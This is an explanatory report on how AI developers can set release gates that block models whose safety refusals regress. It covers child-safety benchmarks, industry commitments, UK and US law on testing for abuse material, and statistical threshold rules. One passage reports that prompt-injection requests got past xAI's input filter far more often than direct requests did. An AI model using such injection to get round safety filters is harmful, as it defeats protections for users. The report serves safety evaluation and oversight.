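*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports KORA's results for models from nine providers. On average, a model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Anthropic's six models had a median score of 75% and differed little from one another. OpenAI's models had a median of 55%, with 53 points between the best and worst, and Mistral's had a median of 13%.

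Most of the failures involve risks other than sexual content. Some of the lowest scores were for schoolwork, with 16% for academic dishonesty and 14% for "cognitive atrophy", the risk that children let the AI do their thinking. Scores for emotional attachment to the chatbot (27%) and mental health (28%) were also poor. Developers may want to know about all these risks, but a developer who would never release a model that sexualises children might still release one that writes essays for them. The overall KORA score is therefore a bad basis for a strict gate, and the scores for individual risks are more useful.

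KORA's comparisons between versions are relevant to release decisions because they show that a provider's newer model can treat children worse than its older one. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 then both scored lower than GPT-5.2. The Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scores fell by roughly 11 points across three consecutive Grok releases. Only Anthropic's models improved steadily. All of these models now have successors, so the results are weak evidence of what children encounter today.

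KORA also tested every model twice, once normally and once after telling it that the user was a child of a particular age. Every model did better when told the age, by 26 points on average. The category figures don't quite fit that average. Herlin gives the largest gain as 27 points and lists others of 21, 14 and 8, so eight equally weighted categories could not average more than about 22. Still, if every model improved, much of the problem lies in recognising children, which better refusal training would not fix. A developer could test each candidate both ways. If a candidate scores poorly only when the age is missing, the likely cause is the system that identifies young users or the model's default behaviour.

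Models that more often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult also scored higher overall. How often they did this statistically accounted for 77% of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.77). But the judge may give credit for such suggestions as part of a good answer, in which case the correlation partly reflects KORA's marking scheme.

Some risks to children fit neither meaning of child safety. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which contains no explicit abuse material, tests whether models help adults to manipulate, impersonate, profile or isolate minors, and how models respond to children who are becoming emotionally dependent on them. An adult preparing to groom a child may ask for nothing sexual, so a test of sexual content could miss the request, and a test for teenage users would never include it. Failure rates across seven leading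 models ranged from 2% to 58%, and the models had different weaknesses. At least one model rarely failed, so developers have little excuse for a high rate. Grooming assistance should have its own score in a release gate, with rules as strict as those for sexual content about minors, because the harm is just as serious.

### What developers have promised

In April 2024, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to child-safety principles called Safety by Design. Invoke joined them that July. The nonprofit Thorn led the work with All Tech Is Human, also a nonprofit. The principles cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance. According to Thorn, companies should stress-test models to see whether they can produce abuse material, assess models before hosting them, and put safeguards in place before making them available.

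Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists the steps the company accepted as a signatory. The company promises to deploy a model in phases when the model's risks are unknown and to watch for abuse before a broad launch. It also promises to include a child-safety section in its model cards and to "maintain the quality" of its safeguards.

None of these commitments sets a minimum refusal rate, a maximum drop from the previous model or a test result that must block a release. Nor do they require a company to withdraw its own model if its safeguards weaken after launch. The promise to maintain safeguards comes closest, because a new model that refuses less would arguably break it, but that would be hard to establish without an agreed test and baseline. Companies did agree to remove from their platforms and search results any models and services built to produce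 abuse material, but that duty wouldn't apply to a new version of ChatGPT that refuses less reliably than the last one.

Portnoff and Simpson collected the companies' accounts of their first year, from April 2024 to April 2025.

| Commitment | What companies reported | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assess models before hosting them | Anthropic and Mistral AI said they assessed every new model. Civitai, which hosts other people's models, did not yet assess new uploads | Which result should stop a release |
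| Deploy in phases | Anthropic said it usually starts with its own staff, then selected customers. Mistral AI starts with about 5% of users | Which finding should halt the rollout |
| Include a child-safety section in model cards | Anthropic had added one, but Mistral AI had not | Which results the section must contain |

Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, also had not yet made child-safety stress tests a regular part of development. Mistral AI had not gone back to assess all its older models. Civitai had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abuse or exploitation material, and 15 of those returned with safeguards. These removals are the closest thing to a rollback in the companies' accounts, but they involved other people's models hosted on Civitai's platform.

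Readers can't tell from the report which companies did best, because Thorn did not audit what the companies reported, and Portnoff and Simpson listed gaps only for companies that agreed to that analysis. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta list no gaps, but those companies may still have had some. On the commitment about model cards, OpenAI said only that it encouraged developers to take ownership of safety through close collaboration with its product team.

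Thorn also concluded that removing abuse material from the training data doesn't make a model safe, because the model may combine what it learnt from innocent pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Developers therefore still need to test the finished model, however carefully they review its data. Another of its conclusions is that outside testers find problems that a company's own staff miss.

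### When a test can be a crime

Outside testing is particularly difficult here because a successful attack on the model may create illegal material. A tester can legally record an image generator's refusal, but if the generator complies, the tester may have committed a crime by making the image. Storing it for later grading may be another offence.

The British Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether AI could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they did. As a result, it said, developers could not tell when safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. Peers heard the same argument that month, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

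Parliament responded with section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act, which came into force on 29 June 2026 and allows the government to create legal defences for authorised testers. The defences can cover tests of whether a technology could be used to create prohibited material, which a release gate would require. They can also cover tests of text models, because one of the listed offences is possessing written advice on sexually abusing children.

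Section 111 doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Ministers must first make regulations, both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and the government must then authorise the particular tester. According to the *Delegated powers memorandum*, the regulations may also set conditions, make it a crime to break them, and provide for fees. A developer that started testing before those steps were complete would still risk prosecution, even with section 111 in force.

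Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a separate offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years, and the section had not come into force by 28 July 2026. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A researcher who obtained such a tool to study it could still need a defence, which the testing regulations can provide.

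Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that US federal law prohibits creating CSAM, or attempting to, even to test or train a safety system. That is Meta's own account of the law, but Google likewise said it tests only "to the extent legally permissible". In October 2025, Thorn was still calling for partnerships between companies and public authorities that would allow lawful testing.

Companies can still do a lot of testing within those limits. Google said it had written more than 19,000 adversarial child-safety prompts, including text prompts about grooming, and had evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. Meta said it tests for violations that come close to CSAM. Anthropic said its own child-safety experts lead its tests and that the employees involved learn how to report and preserve illegal material. These methods can show that a model's safeguards are weakening, but they may not show whether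 an image generator would produce the worst material, even if a company says it has tested all its models for child safety.

The European Union has also banned AI-generated CSAM, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The ban gives developers a stronger reason to test their models, but it doesn't in itself protect the people who run the tests.

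### Reports to NCMEC

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for CSAM, but many do. Anthropic told Portnoff and Simpson that it had found 859 instances of CSAM in material submitted to its services and reported all of them. Google said that in 2025 it found and reported CSAM in datasets it was preparing for training.

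This duty applies to particular material, so a developer doesn't have to tell NCMEC that its new model refuses fewer harmful requests. The reports could still help to identify a bad release if they included the model's version, because the developer could then see whether reports had increased after an update. Stability AI has promised to mark reports that involve generative AI. Thorn wants companies to add the prompts and details of the model when they have them, to help the police decide which cases may involve a child in immediate danger.

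## How is a blocking threshold set?

A blocking threshold needs a limit on how unsafe the candidate model may be and a rule for how much evidence the developer must have that the model is within that limit. The same limit can block or pass the same model depending on whether someone must prove that the model is within the limit or that it exceeds it.

### Four rules

In the formulas below, b is the baseline's share of safe responses in one harm category, measured by a score such as not_unsafe, and c is the candidate's. The unsafe shares are therefore 1 − b and 1 − c.

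A floor requires c ≥ F, where F is the minimum score. It needs no baseline and is easy to understand, but it allows a large drop in score when the current model is well above the floor. With a floor of 95%, a developer could replace a model that scores 99.5% with one that scores 95%, and users would get ten times as many unsafe responses.

A maximum-drop rule requires b − c ≤ D, where b is the baseline model's refusal rate, c is the new model's, and D is the largest drop allowed. This prevents a sudden collapse, but it treats all one-point falls alike. A fall from 80% to 79% raises unsafe responses from 20 in 100 to 21, a 5% increase, while a fall from 99% to 98% doubles them from 1 in 100 to 2.

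A limit on the relative rise in unsafe responses accounts for that difference. It requires (1 − c) / (1 − b) ≤ 1 + R, where R is the largest tolerated increase. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, failures on the self-harm test rose from 0.50% for Grok 4.5 to 0.84% for Grok 4.6. A gate that allowed refusals to drop by half a percentage point would pass the new model, while one that allowed a 50% relative rise in failures would block it, because failures rose by 68%. Some of the rise may be chance, since the card gives no error margins for the test. The relative rule is unstable when failures are very rare. If the baseline fails on one of 1,000 prompts, a single extra failure doubles the rate, and if it fails on none, the ratio is undefined.

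The fourth rule is a non-inferiority test. The developer sets a margin, M, which is the largest drop it will accept. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for c − b, which is a range of differences compatible with the data, and passes the candidate only if the lower end, L, is above −M.

In this invented example, the candidate passes two of these rules and fails the other two. The baseline answered 990 of 1,000 prompts safely, and the candidate answered 980 safely. Eighteen responses changed from safe to unsafe, and eight changed from unsafe to safe.

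| Rule | Passes if | Limit chosen | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | c ≥ F | F = 97% | 98% | Pass |
| Maximum drop | b − c ≤ D | D = 1.5 points | 1 point | Pass |
| Maximum relative rise | (1 − c) / (1 − b) ≤ 1 + R | R = 50% | 100% | Block |
| Non-inferiority | L > −M | M = 1.5 points | L = −2.0 points | Block |

A developer can combine the rules, and for a serious category it probably should, since each covers for a weakness in another.

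### Choosing the limit

A developer can estimate how many more unsafe responses a drop in the refusal rate would cause, but statistics can't determine how many are acceptable. If users send 50,000 disallowed requests a month in one category, and the test resembles those requests, a one-percentage-point drop means about 500 more unsafe responses a month before any filtering. Many people would tolerate that increase for gory fiction, but few would for advice on grooming a child.

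Blocking every measured drop works badly, even for sexual content about minors, where the obvious limit is no drop at all. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model tested twice will rarely get exactly the same score. Ignoring ties, D = 0 would block about half of all updates that had no effect on safety. A non-inferiority test with M = 0 would block about 97.5% of them.

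A different problem with banning any unsafe response is that the rule gets harder to pass as the test gets larger, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to test less. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A small positive margin with a large test is more workable, especially if someone also reads every failure.

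The developer should write down the limit before running the test. A team that already knows the candidate's refusal rate fell by 1.8 points can easily persuade itself that a two-point drop is acceptable.

### The same two-point fall in two tests

Suppose a developer tests the baseline and candidate models on 400 prompts in one category. The baseline responds safely to 380 (95%) and the candidate to 372 (93%).

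| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline safe** | 366 | 14 | 380 |
| **Baseline unsafe** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The two models got the same verdict on 380 prompts, so those prompts don't help determine which model is safer. The exact paired McNemar test therefore uses only the other 20, where the verdict changed from safe to unsafe 14 times and from unsafe to safe 6 times. If the models were equally safe, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 14 or more of the 20 would be to unsafe 5.8% of the time. Doubling that to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.12. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this test finds no significant regression.

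The measured change is (6 − 14) / 400, or −2.0 points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is √(14 + 6 − 8²/400) / 400, or about 1.1 points. The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4.2 to +0.2 points. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but also with a loss of four points. If the developer had chosen a margin of four points, the candidate would narrowly fail the non-inferiority test.

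Now suppose the developer runs 1,600 prompts and every proportion stays the same.

| | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Became unsafe | 14 | 56 |
| Became safe | 6 | 24 |
| Measured fall | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| McNemar p-value | 0.12 | 0.0005 |
| 95% interval for the change | −4.2 to +0.2 | −3.1 to −0.9 |
| Gate that blocks significant regressions | Pass | Block |
| Gate that requires non-inferiority within 4 points | Block | Pass |

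The larger test leaves little doubt that the candidate is worse, but the loss is probably no more than about three points. Both verdicts reverse even though the measured fall is the same in both tests.

The two gates place the burden of proof differently. A gate that blocks only significant regressions lets a candidate through unless the test detects a loss of safety, so a weak test makes release more likely. In this example, a 400-prompt McNemar test would miss a real two-point loss roughly two times in three. A non-inferiority gate blocks the candidate until the developer shows that it is safe enough, so a weak test makes delay more likely. The developer chooses the size of the test and benefits from an early release, which is a strong reason to place the burden on the developer in categories where a mistake could do serious harm.

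Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the two models get different verdicts on 5% of prompts, as they did here, an equally safe candidate needs about 245 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing with a four-point margin. It needs about 980 with a two-point margin and 3,900 with a one-point margin. The approximate formula is n = 7.85 × q / M², where n is the number of prompts, q is the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ, and M is the margin, with q and M written as decimals.

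Running both models on the same prompts narrows the interval. If the developer had tested each model on a separate set of 400 prompts, the interval would have been about −5.3 to +1.3 points, because some of the difference might have come from one set being harder.

OpenAI uses the McNemar test in its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model, and marks each significant change with an asterisk. It describes the rest as "comparable", which it defines as not significantly different. The score for hate fell 7.7 points, from 0.904 to 0.827, without an asterisk, while a 5.1-point fall for sexual content got one. Sexual content involving minors fell from 0.845 to 0.810, also without an asterisk. A bigger fall can be less significant if the category has fewer prompts or if more responses changed in both directions,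 but the table gives neither number.

Extremism is a clearer case. The score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, which would be three new failures if the set contains 53 prompts, as its scores suggest. The baseline had no failures, so none of the changes could have been improvements. Three changes, all in the same direction, give a p-value of 0.25. Five would give 0.06, and the result would become significant only with six, a fall of more than 11 points. The label "comparable" is therefore not very informative for a set that small. OpenAI doesn't claim that the asterisks decide whether it releases a model, but a developer that used them that way would be setting a very lenient threshold for its smallest categories.

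### When failures are rare

The most serious categories often have the fewest failures, so a test may find none even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Finding no failures in 300 prompts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 prompts, that upper bound falls to about 0.1%.

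Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.5 both complied with 0.00% of requests in xAI's child-safety suite, but xAI does not report how many prompts the suite contains. If it contained 100 conversations, either model could still fail in as many as 3% of similar ones, compared with 0.03% if it contained 10,000. The two models also might not be equally safe, because the test could have been too small to reveal a difference in their failure rates.

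Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes far more prompts than showing that the rate is below a limit. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise from 1 failure in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a developer needs about 23,500 prompts. A human expert can't write that many good prompts for a single category. Harder prompts, like those in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, reduce the number needed because both of the models being compared fail more often.

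The 3/n rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. xAI translates its general refusal prompts from English into five other languages, but 100 requests in six languages count as fewer than 600 independent prompts if a model tends to respond the same way to every translation. The same problem applies to 1,000 prompts that a team generated by rewording 50.

### False alarms across categories

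A developer that tests more categories will see more false alarms. Suppose a candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline in all eight categories, and each significance test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That figure includes false improvements. The chance of at least one false regression, which would block a harmless update, is about 18%.

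The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eight categories, a regression would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.00625. The chance of at least one false alarm falls back to about 5%, but real regressions become harder to detect, especially in the small categories that already had too few prompts. Adding a test for gore would also make the test for child abuse less sensitive. A developer can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of the 5% for the gravest category and dividing the rest among the others.

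Non-inferiority gates don't need this correction. A candidate has to pass in every category, so if its true drop in one category exceeds the margin, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that category's test, however many categories there are. Extra categories do make a good candidate more likely to fail at least one test. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of eight tests, it has only a 17% chance of passing all eight. Raising the chance for each test to 99% raises the combined chance to 92%, but requires about 2.3 times as many prompts per category.

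Looking at each category separately can also hide a pattern. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on all four of OpenAI's image tests (hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content). OpenAI described the two models as on par and the regressions as minor, with low statistical significance. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have fallen about one time in 16. The four drops together are weak evidence of a real decline, but stronger evidence than one drop would be if the other three scores had risen.

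### Asking more than once

Because responses vary, a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, so a user who is refused can try again. If a model complies with a particular harmful request 1% of the time, a user who tries ten times has almost a 10% chance of getting the harmful answer, and one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. A test that samples only one response will usually record the request as safe.

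Developers can sample several responses to each prompt, but counting each response as a separate prompt makes the interval too narrow. Ten responses to each of 400 prompts, for example, would enter the formulas above as 4,000 independent prompts. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from randomness in the models' responses, but not the error that arises if the 400 prompts happen to suit one of the models. It is safer to calculate each model's share of safe responses on each prompt, take the difference, and treat the 400 differences as the data.

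An average can also hide how failures are distributed across prompts. Two models could each produce unsafe responses 1% of the time on the same 100 prompts, with one complying with every request about once in 100 attempts and the other always complying with one request and never with the rest. With ten responses per prompt, the first model would fail at least once on nine or ten of the prompts, and the second on just one. A persistent user can exploit the first model's general weakness, while the developer may be able to repair the second model's failure on one request. A gate could score each prompt by its worst response as well as by its average.

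A developer can misuse the same randomness by rerunning the whole test until the candidate passes. A candidate with a 25% chance of passing on each run has a 76% chance of passing at least once in five runs. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and count them all.

### Test sets wear out

xAI has used one set of disallowed requests for several models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the set contains several thousand prompts in six languages and had already served for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. xAI used it again for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Reuse alone didn't make the scores comparable. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the results in earlier cards covered only the English prompts, so the new multilingual results weren't comparable with them.

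Reusing test prompts also inflates scores over time, even if nobody trains on them. If a team makes 20 versions of a candidate, each with a 95% chance of responding safely to any of 400 prompts, the best score will typically be about 97% by chance alone. A team that picks that version for its score will overestimate its rate of safe responses by about two percentage points. The same bias builds up more slowly when developers keep whichever training methods did well on the last test. Training on similar prompts is worse, because the model may learn to decline those requests without learning to decline others like them.

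A developer can keep a separate set of prompts for the release decision and use it only once per candidate. The people who train the model should see the result but not the individual prompts, because they could fix the failures they see without fixing the broader weakness. When the team needs to replace prompts, it can replace a portion at a time.

### Small drops that add up

Comparing each candidate only with the version that users have now allows a slow decline in refusals. If a gate tolerates a drop of one point from the previous version, and every update loses 0.8 points, every update passes. A rule that tolerates a total drop of two points from version 1 would block the third update, which brings the total drop to 2.4 points.

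| Version | Score | Drop from previous version | Limit of 1 point from previous | Drop from version 1 | Limit of 2 points from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | | | | |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.8 | Pass | 0.8 | Pass |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.8 | Pass | 1.6 | Pass |
| 4 | 95.6% | 0.8 | Pass | 2.4 | Block |
| 5 | 94.8% | 0.8 | Pass | 3.2 | Block |
| 6 | 94.0% | 0.8 | Pass | 4.0 | Block |

Every update passes the first rule, but version 6 gives three times as many unsafe responses as version 1. Comparing every update with version 1 stops the decline at version 4.

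Significance tests can miss a gradual decline just as easily if they compare each version only with the one before it. On 400 prompts, a 0.8-point loss is a net change of about three responses, which no reasonable test would distinguish from chance. The total loss between versions 1 and 6 is 16 responses. If 22 responses became unsafe and 6 became safe, a test comparing those two versions would give a p-value of about 0.004.

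A floor of 96% would also have blocked version 4, but a reference model remains useful when the test changes. If the developer introduces harder prompts, a floor of 96% may become impossible to meet or lose its meaning, whereas the developer can run the old model on the new test to get a new score for comparison. This requires keeping the old model in working order, which costs much less than training a new one.

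The threshold should also protect gains. Suppose version 2 had improved to 99.5%. A limit of two points below version 1's 98% would still let version 3 fall to 96%. Comparing each version with the previous one as well as with the fixed reference would catch that drop. The developer could also raise the reference after a lasting improvement, but should do so deliberately and rarely, because a reference that moved after every release would just be the previous version.

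Google's published comparisons have this structure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* compares the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the 3.8 card compares 3.8 with 3.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes 3.7 as based on 3.6, so a weakness could carry over from one model to the next. Readers can't safely add up the reported changes to get the total change across the series, because Google keeps revising the tests. However, when specialists tried to break 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro for problems outside its strict content policies. The specialists found no egregious concerns. OpenAI reruns several older models and lists their results beside the new model's, which makes longer-term changes easier to see, although the asterisks in its tables refer only to the latest predecessor.

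### The limits developers have published

xAI published an unusually clear number and then dropped it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. In the terms used above, that is a floor of just over 95%. It applied to an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and not to child safety or any other harm category. The framework's only other numerical condition was that a model lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI said it planned to add more.

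*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay about that document's August 2025 predecessor, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, quotes the same 1-in-20 limit. It criticizes xAI for not reporting whether it had met the limit, and argues that meeting it would be little evidence of safety. It also notes that xAI never specified whether the limit included jailbreaks.

That omission could decide the outcome, as the results for Grok 4.1 suggest. xAI reported how often its input filter failed to stop restricted questions. For direct requests, the filter missed 3% in biology and none in chemistry, both within the limit of 1 in 20. When the requests included prompt injection, meaning text designed to override the system's instructions, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. Grok might have declined some of the questions that got past the filter, so these figures don't establish whether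 the whole system exceeded the limit. But when results vary this much with the type of request, a limit that doesn't specify the test conditions is hard to interpret.

xAI also did not specify how much evidence was needed to show that a model met the limit. A model that answered 9 of 200 restricted questions would appear to pass, with a rate of 4.5%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 8%. If xAI had required the whole interval to be below 5%, this model would have failed.

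xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer contains the 1-in-20 limit or any numerical replacement. xAI now refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and says its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. There is a reasonable case for that, since a single number from a poor test shouldn't settle a release. But a company can use judgement to block a model that meets a numerical limit without abandoning the limit. By removing it, xAI has made it harder for anyone outside to tell when a model has fallen short. The Grok 4.6 card still reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, although the framework gives no values for them.

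Google has thresholds for child safety but doesn't publish them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed for child safety. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, published ten months later, repeats the statement. The word "required" suggests that a model that missed the thresholds would not launch without an exception. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). For outside developers, Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* recommends measuring their own models against launch criteria throughout training.

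Google DeepMind does not say in either Gemini card whether the child-safety threshold is a floor, a maximum drop or something else. Both cards list it under the results of human red teaming, where specialists try to provoke failures, so it may concern the number or severity of those failures instead of a percentage on a fixed test. Google DeepMind also reports that 3.8 Flash was similar to or better than 3.7 Flash on content safety, including child safety, in the same exercise. It therefore appears to check child safety against both a set standard and the previous model, which is a sound combination. Without the numbers, nobody outside Google can tell whether a Gemini model cleared the threshold easily or narrowly.

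## When does a drop lead to an investigation, and when does it block the release?

In an investigation, the developer checks whether a drop is real and what caused it. A block prevents the developer from releasing the candidate until the developer has met a stated condition, such as repairing the model or correcting the test. Either can happen without the other. A developer can investigate a small drop while the release goes ahead, or block a model at once because nobody ran the child-safety test.

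The right response depends mainly on whether the drop exceeds the limit and whether chance could explain it. This is one reasonable set of rules for refusals.

| | Drop within the limit | Drop beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance is an unlikely explanation** | Investigate, and usually let the release continue | Block and investigate |
| **Chance could explain it** | Pass, if the test was large enough | Hold the release and collect more data |

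### NVIDIA's two commands

NVIDIA's testing software, NeMo Evaluator, has one command for investigating a drop and another for deciding whether it blocks the release. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes the first, `compare`, which applies the exact paired McNemar test to a single benchmark. The command also lists every question on which the two models got different verdicts, shows both responses side by side, and writes a report for release reviewers.

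The `compare` command returns BLOCK for a significant regression larger than the limit, WARN for a significant change below it, INCONCLUSIVE if there is too little data, and PASS otherwise. The default limit of five percentage points is far too loose for refusals, because a model whose unsafe responses rose from 2% to 6% would get only a warning.

The `gate` command checks a set of benchmarks, which a policy file classifies as critical, supporting or advisory. Critical and supporting benchmarks can both block a release and differ only in how large a drop they allow. In NVIDIA's main example, the limit is 1 point for critical benchmarks and 1.5 points for supporting ones. Advisory results appear in the report but never affect the verdict. Each benchmark gets one of four statuses.

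| Status | Meaning | Effect if the benchmark is critical or supporting |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | The drop is within the limit | GO, if all the others pass too |
| BREACH | The drop exceeds the limit | NO-GO |
| MISSING | One or both models have no result for a required benchmark | NO-GO |
| INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE | There are fewer than 10 paired items, or no item-by-item results | INCONCLUSIVE, unless another benchmark causes a NO-GO |

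Even a misspelt benchmark name produces MISSING, so a clerical error delays the release instead of letting an untested model through. But the gate checks only for benchmarks listed in the policy file, so if nobody adds the test for grooming assistance, the gate will never report it as missing.

Ten items is a very low minimum. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the gate, a drop beyond the limit counts as insufficient evidence if the sample is too small for significance, but the definition of that status includes only the two conditions in the table. If the gate follows the definition, the measured drop alone decides most cases. With a 1-point limit, 400 prompts and models that disagree on 5% of them, the gate would block about 16% of updates that caused no real change in the score and pass a real two-point loss about 22% of the time.

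### A refusal policy in the same form

NVIDIA's examples don't cover refusals, so the policy and results below are invented, but they use the same tiers and statuses. The score is not_unsafe in every row except the one for benign questions, where it is the share of questions the model answers.

| Test | Tier | Largest drop allowed | Measured change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Critical | 0.5 points | −0.2 | PASS |
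| Grooming assistance | Critical | 0.5 points | Not run | MISSING |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | Critical | 1 point | −0.6 | PASS |
| Hate | Supporting | 2 points | −2.6 | BREACH |
| Benign questions | Supporting | 2 points | +1.1 | PASS |
| Mild profanity | Advisory | 2 points | −4.0 | BREACH |

The verdict is NO-GO because the grooming test is missing and the score on hate dropped. The larger drop on profanity does not affect the verdict. The team would next run the missing test and use `compare` to see which responses on hate had changed.

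NVIDIA recommends running the gate first, then running `compare` only on benchmarks that fail. For refusals, running `compare` on every category would be better. On a large enough test, the 0.6-point drop on self-harm could be statistically significant, and someone should find out why it happened even though it is within the limit.

The format also has no field for a minimum score, so the gate can detect that a model got worse but not that it was poor to begin with. A developer would need a separate check for that.

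### What an investigation has to separate

Several different problems can produce the same drop.

| Possible cause | How to check | What to do if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty run | Compare the settings, prompts and instructions given to each model | Rerun the test |
| Sampling noise | Test both models on more prompts | Use the combined result |
| Grader error | Have people read responses without knowing which model wrote them | Fix the grader and regrade both models |
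| Bad test items | Check each prompt against the policy | Correct or remove them for both models |
| Policy change | Grade both models under the old and new policies | Judge both under the new policy |
| Real regression | Look for the same weakness on new prompts | Repair the model or add a safeguard |

Faulty test runs can go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days later because it had misconfigured the original tests.

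To check whether a drop in refusals is noise, the team has to rerun the whole test or, better, write new prompts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing each of 400 prompts, and it fails 20. If the team reruns only those 20, about 19 will pass, and the failures will look like flukes. But rerunning the other 380 would produce about 19 new failures.

After ruling out the other causes, a developer still needs to find where the regression occurs and what caused it. The failures may cluster in one language or appear only late in long conversations. A developer that tests training changes separately before combining them, as OpenAI does, can also check which change introduced the weakness.

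### GPT-5.5 and the translation requests

OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on hate (0.868, down from 0.943) to translation requests that its policies permit. A rule blocking any model whose score fell by more than two points would have stopped the release, and OpenAI would have been right to lift the block after investigating.

Before lifting the block, the developer should check that the explanation for the drop accounts for all of it. In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, the baseline fails 6 and the candidate fails 13. Ten of the prompts are permitted translation requests. If the baseline failed 2 of those ten and the candidate failed 9, removing them leaves each model with 4 failures in 90, and the drop disappears. If the candidate failed 6 of them instead, it still has 7 failures in the remaining 90 against the baseline's 4, and nearly half of the drop remains. OpenAI published no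 corrected score for either model, so readers can't make this check for GPT-5.5.

A team that investigates only surprising drops creates the same kind of bias as one that reviews only flagged responses, because it misses the errors that made its new model look better. GPT-5.5's score for extremism fell by the same 7.5 points, from 1.000 to 0.925, and OpenAI gave no specific explanation, noting in the card only that the regressions in "most categories" were not statistically significant.

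### GPT-5.6 Sol and the simulated conversations

In August 2026, OpenAI's new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it replaced, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's other self-harm tests showed no such drop.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
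| Prompts with images | 0.894 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Users under 18 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Simulated conversations | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

In the simulations, the share of messages that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The new model may have had a weakness that appears only as a conversation develops, which the standard test could miss. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released the same day, scored 0.911 in the simulations, also well below the June update.

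The June update was the right baseline for a release decision because it was the version people were using. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than that update but better than the May one. The June score had jumped by 11.5 points, and if luck contributed to that jump, part of the later drop was a return to normal.

OpenAI also tested the new model with real users and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the live and offline results differed. It had done the same with GPT-5.3 Instant in March. In both cases, a reassuring live test was enough for OpenAI to release a model that had done worse in offline tests.

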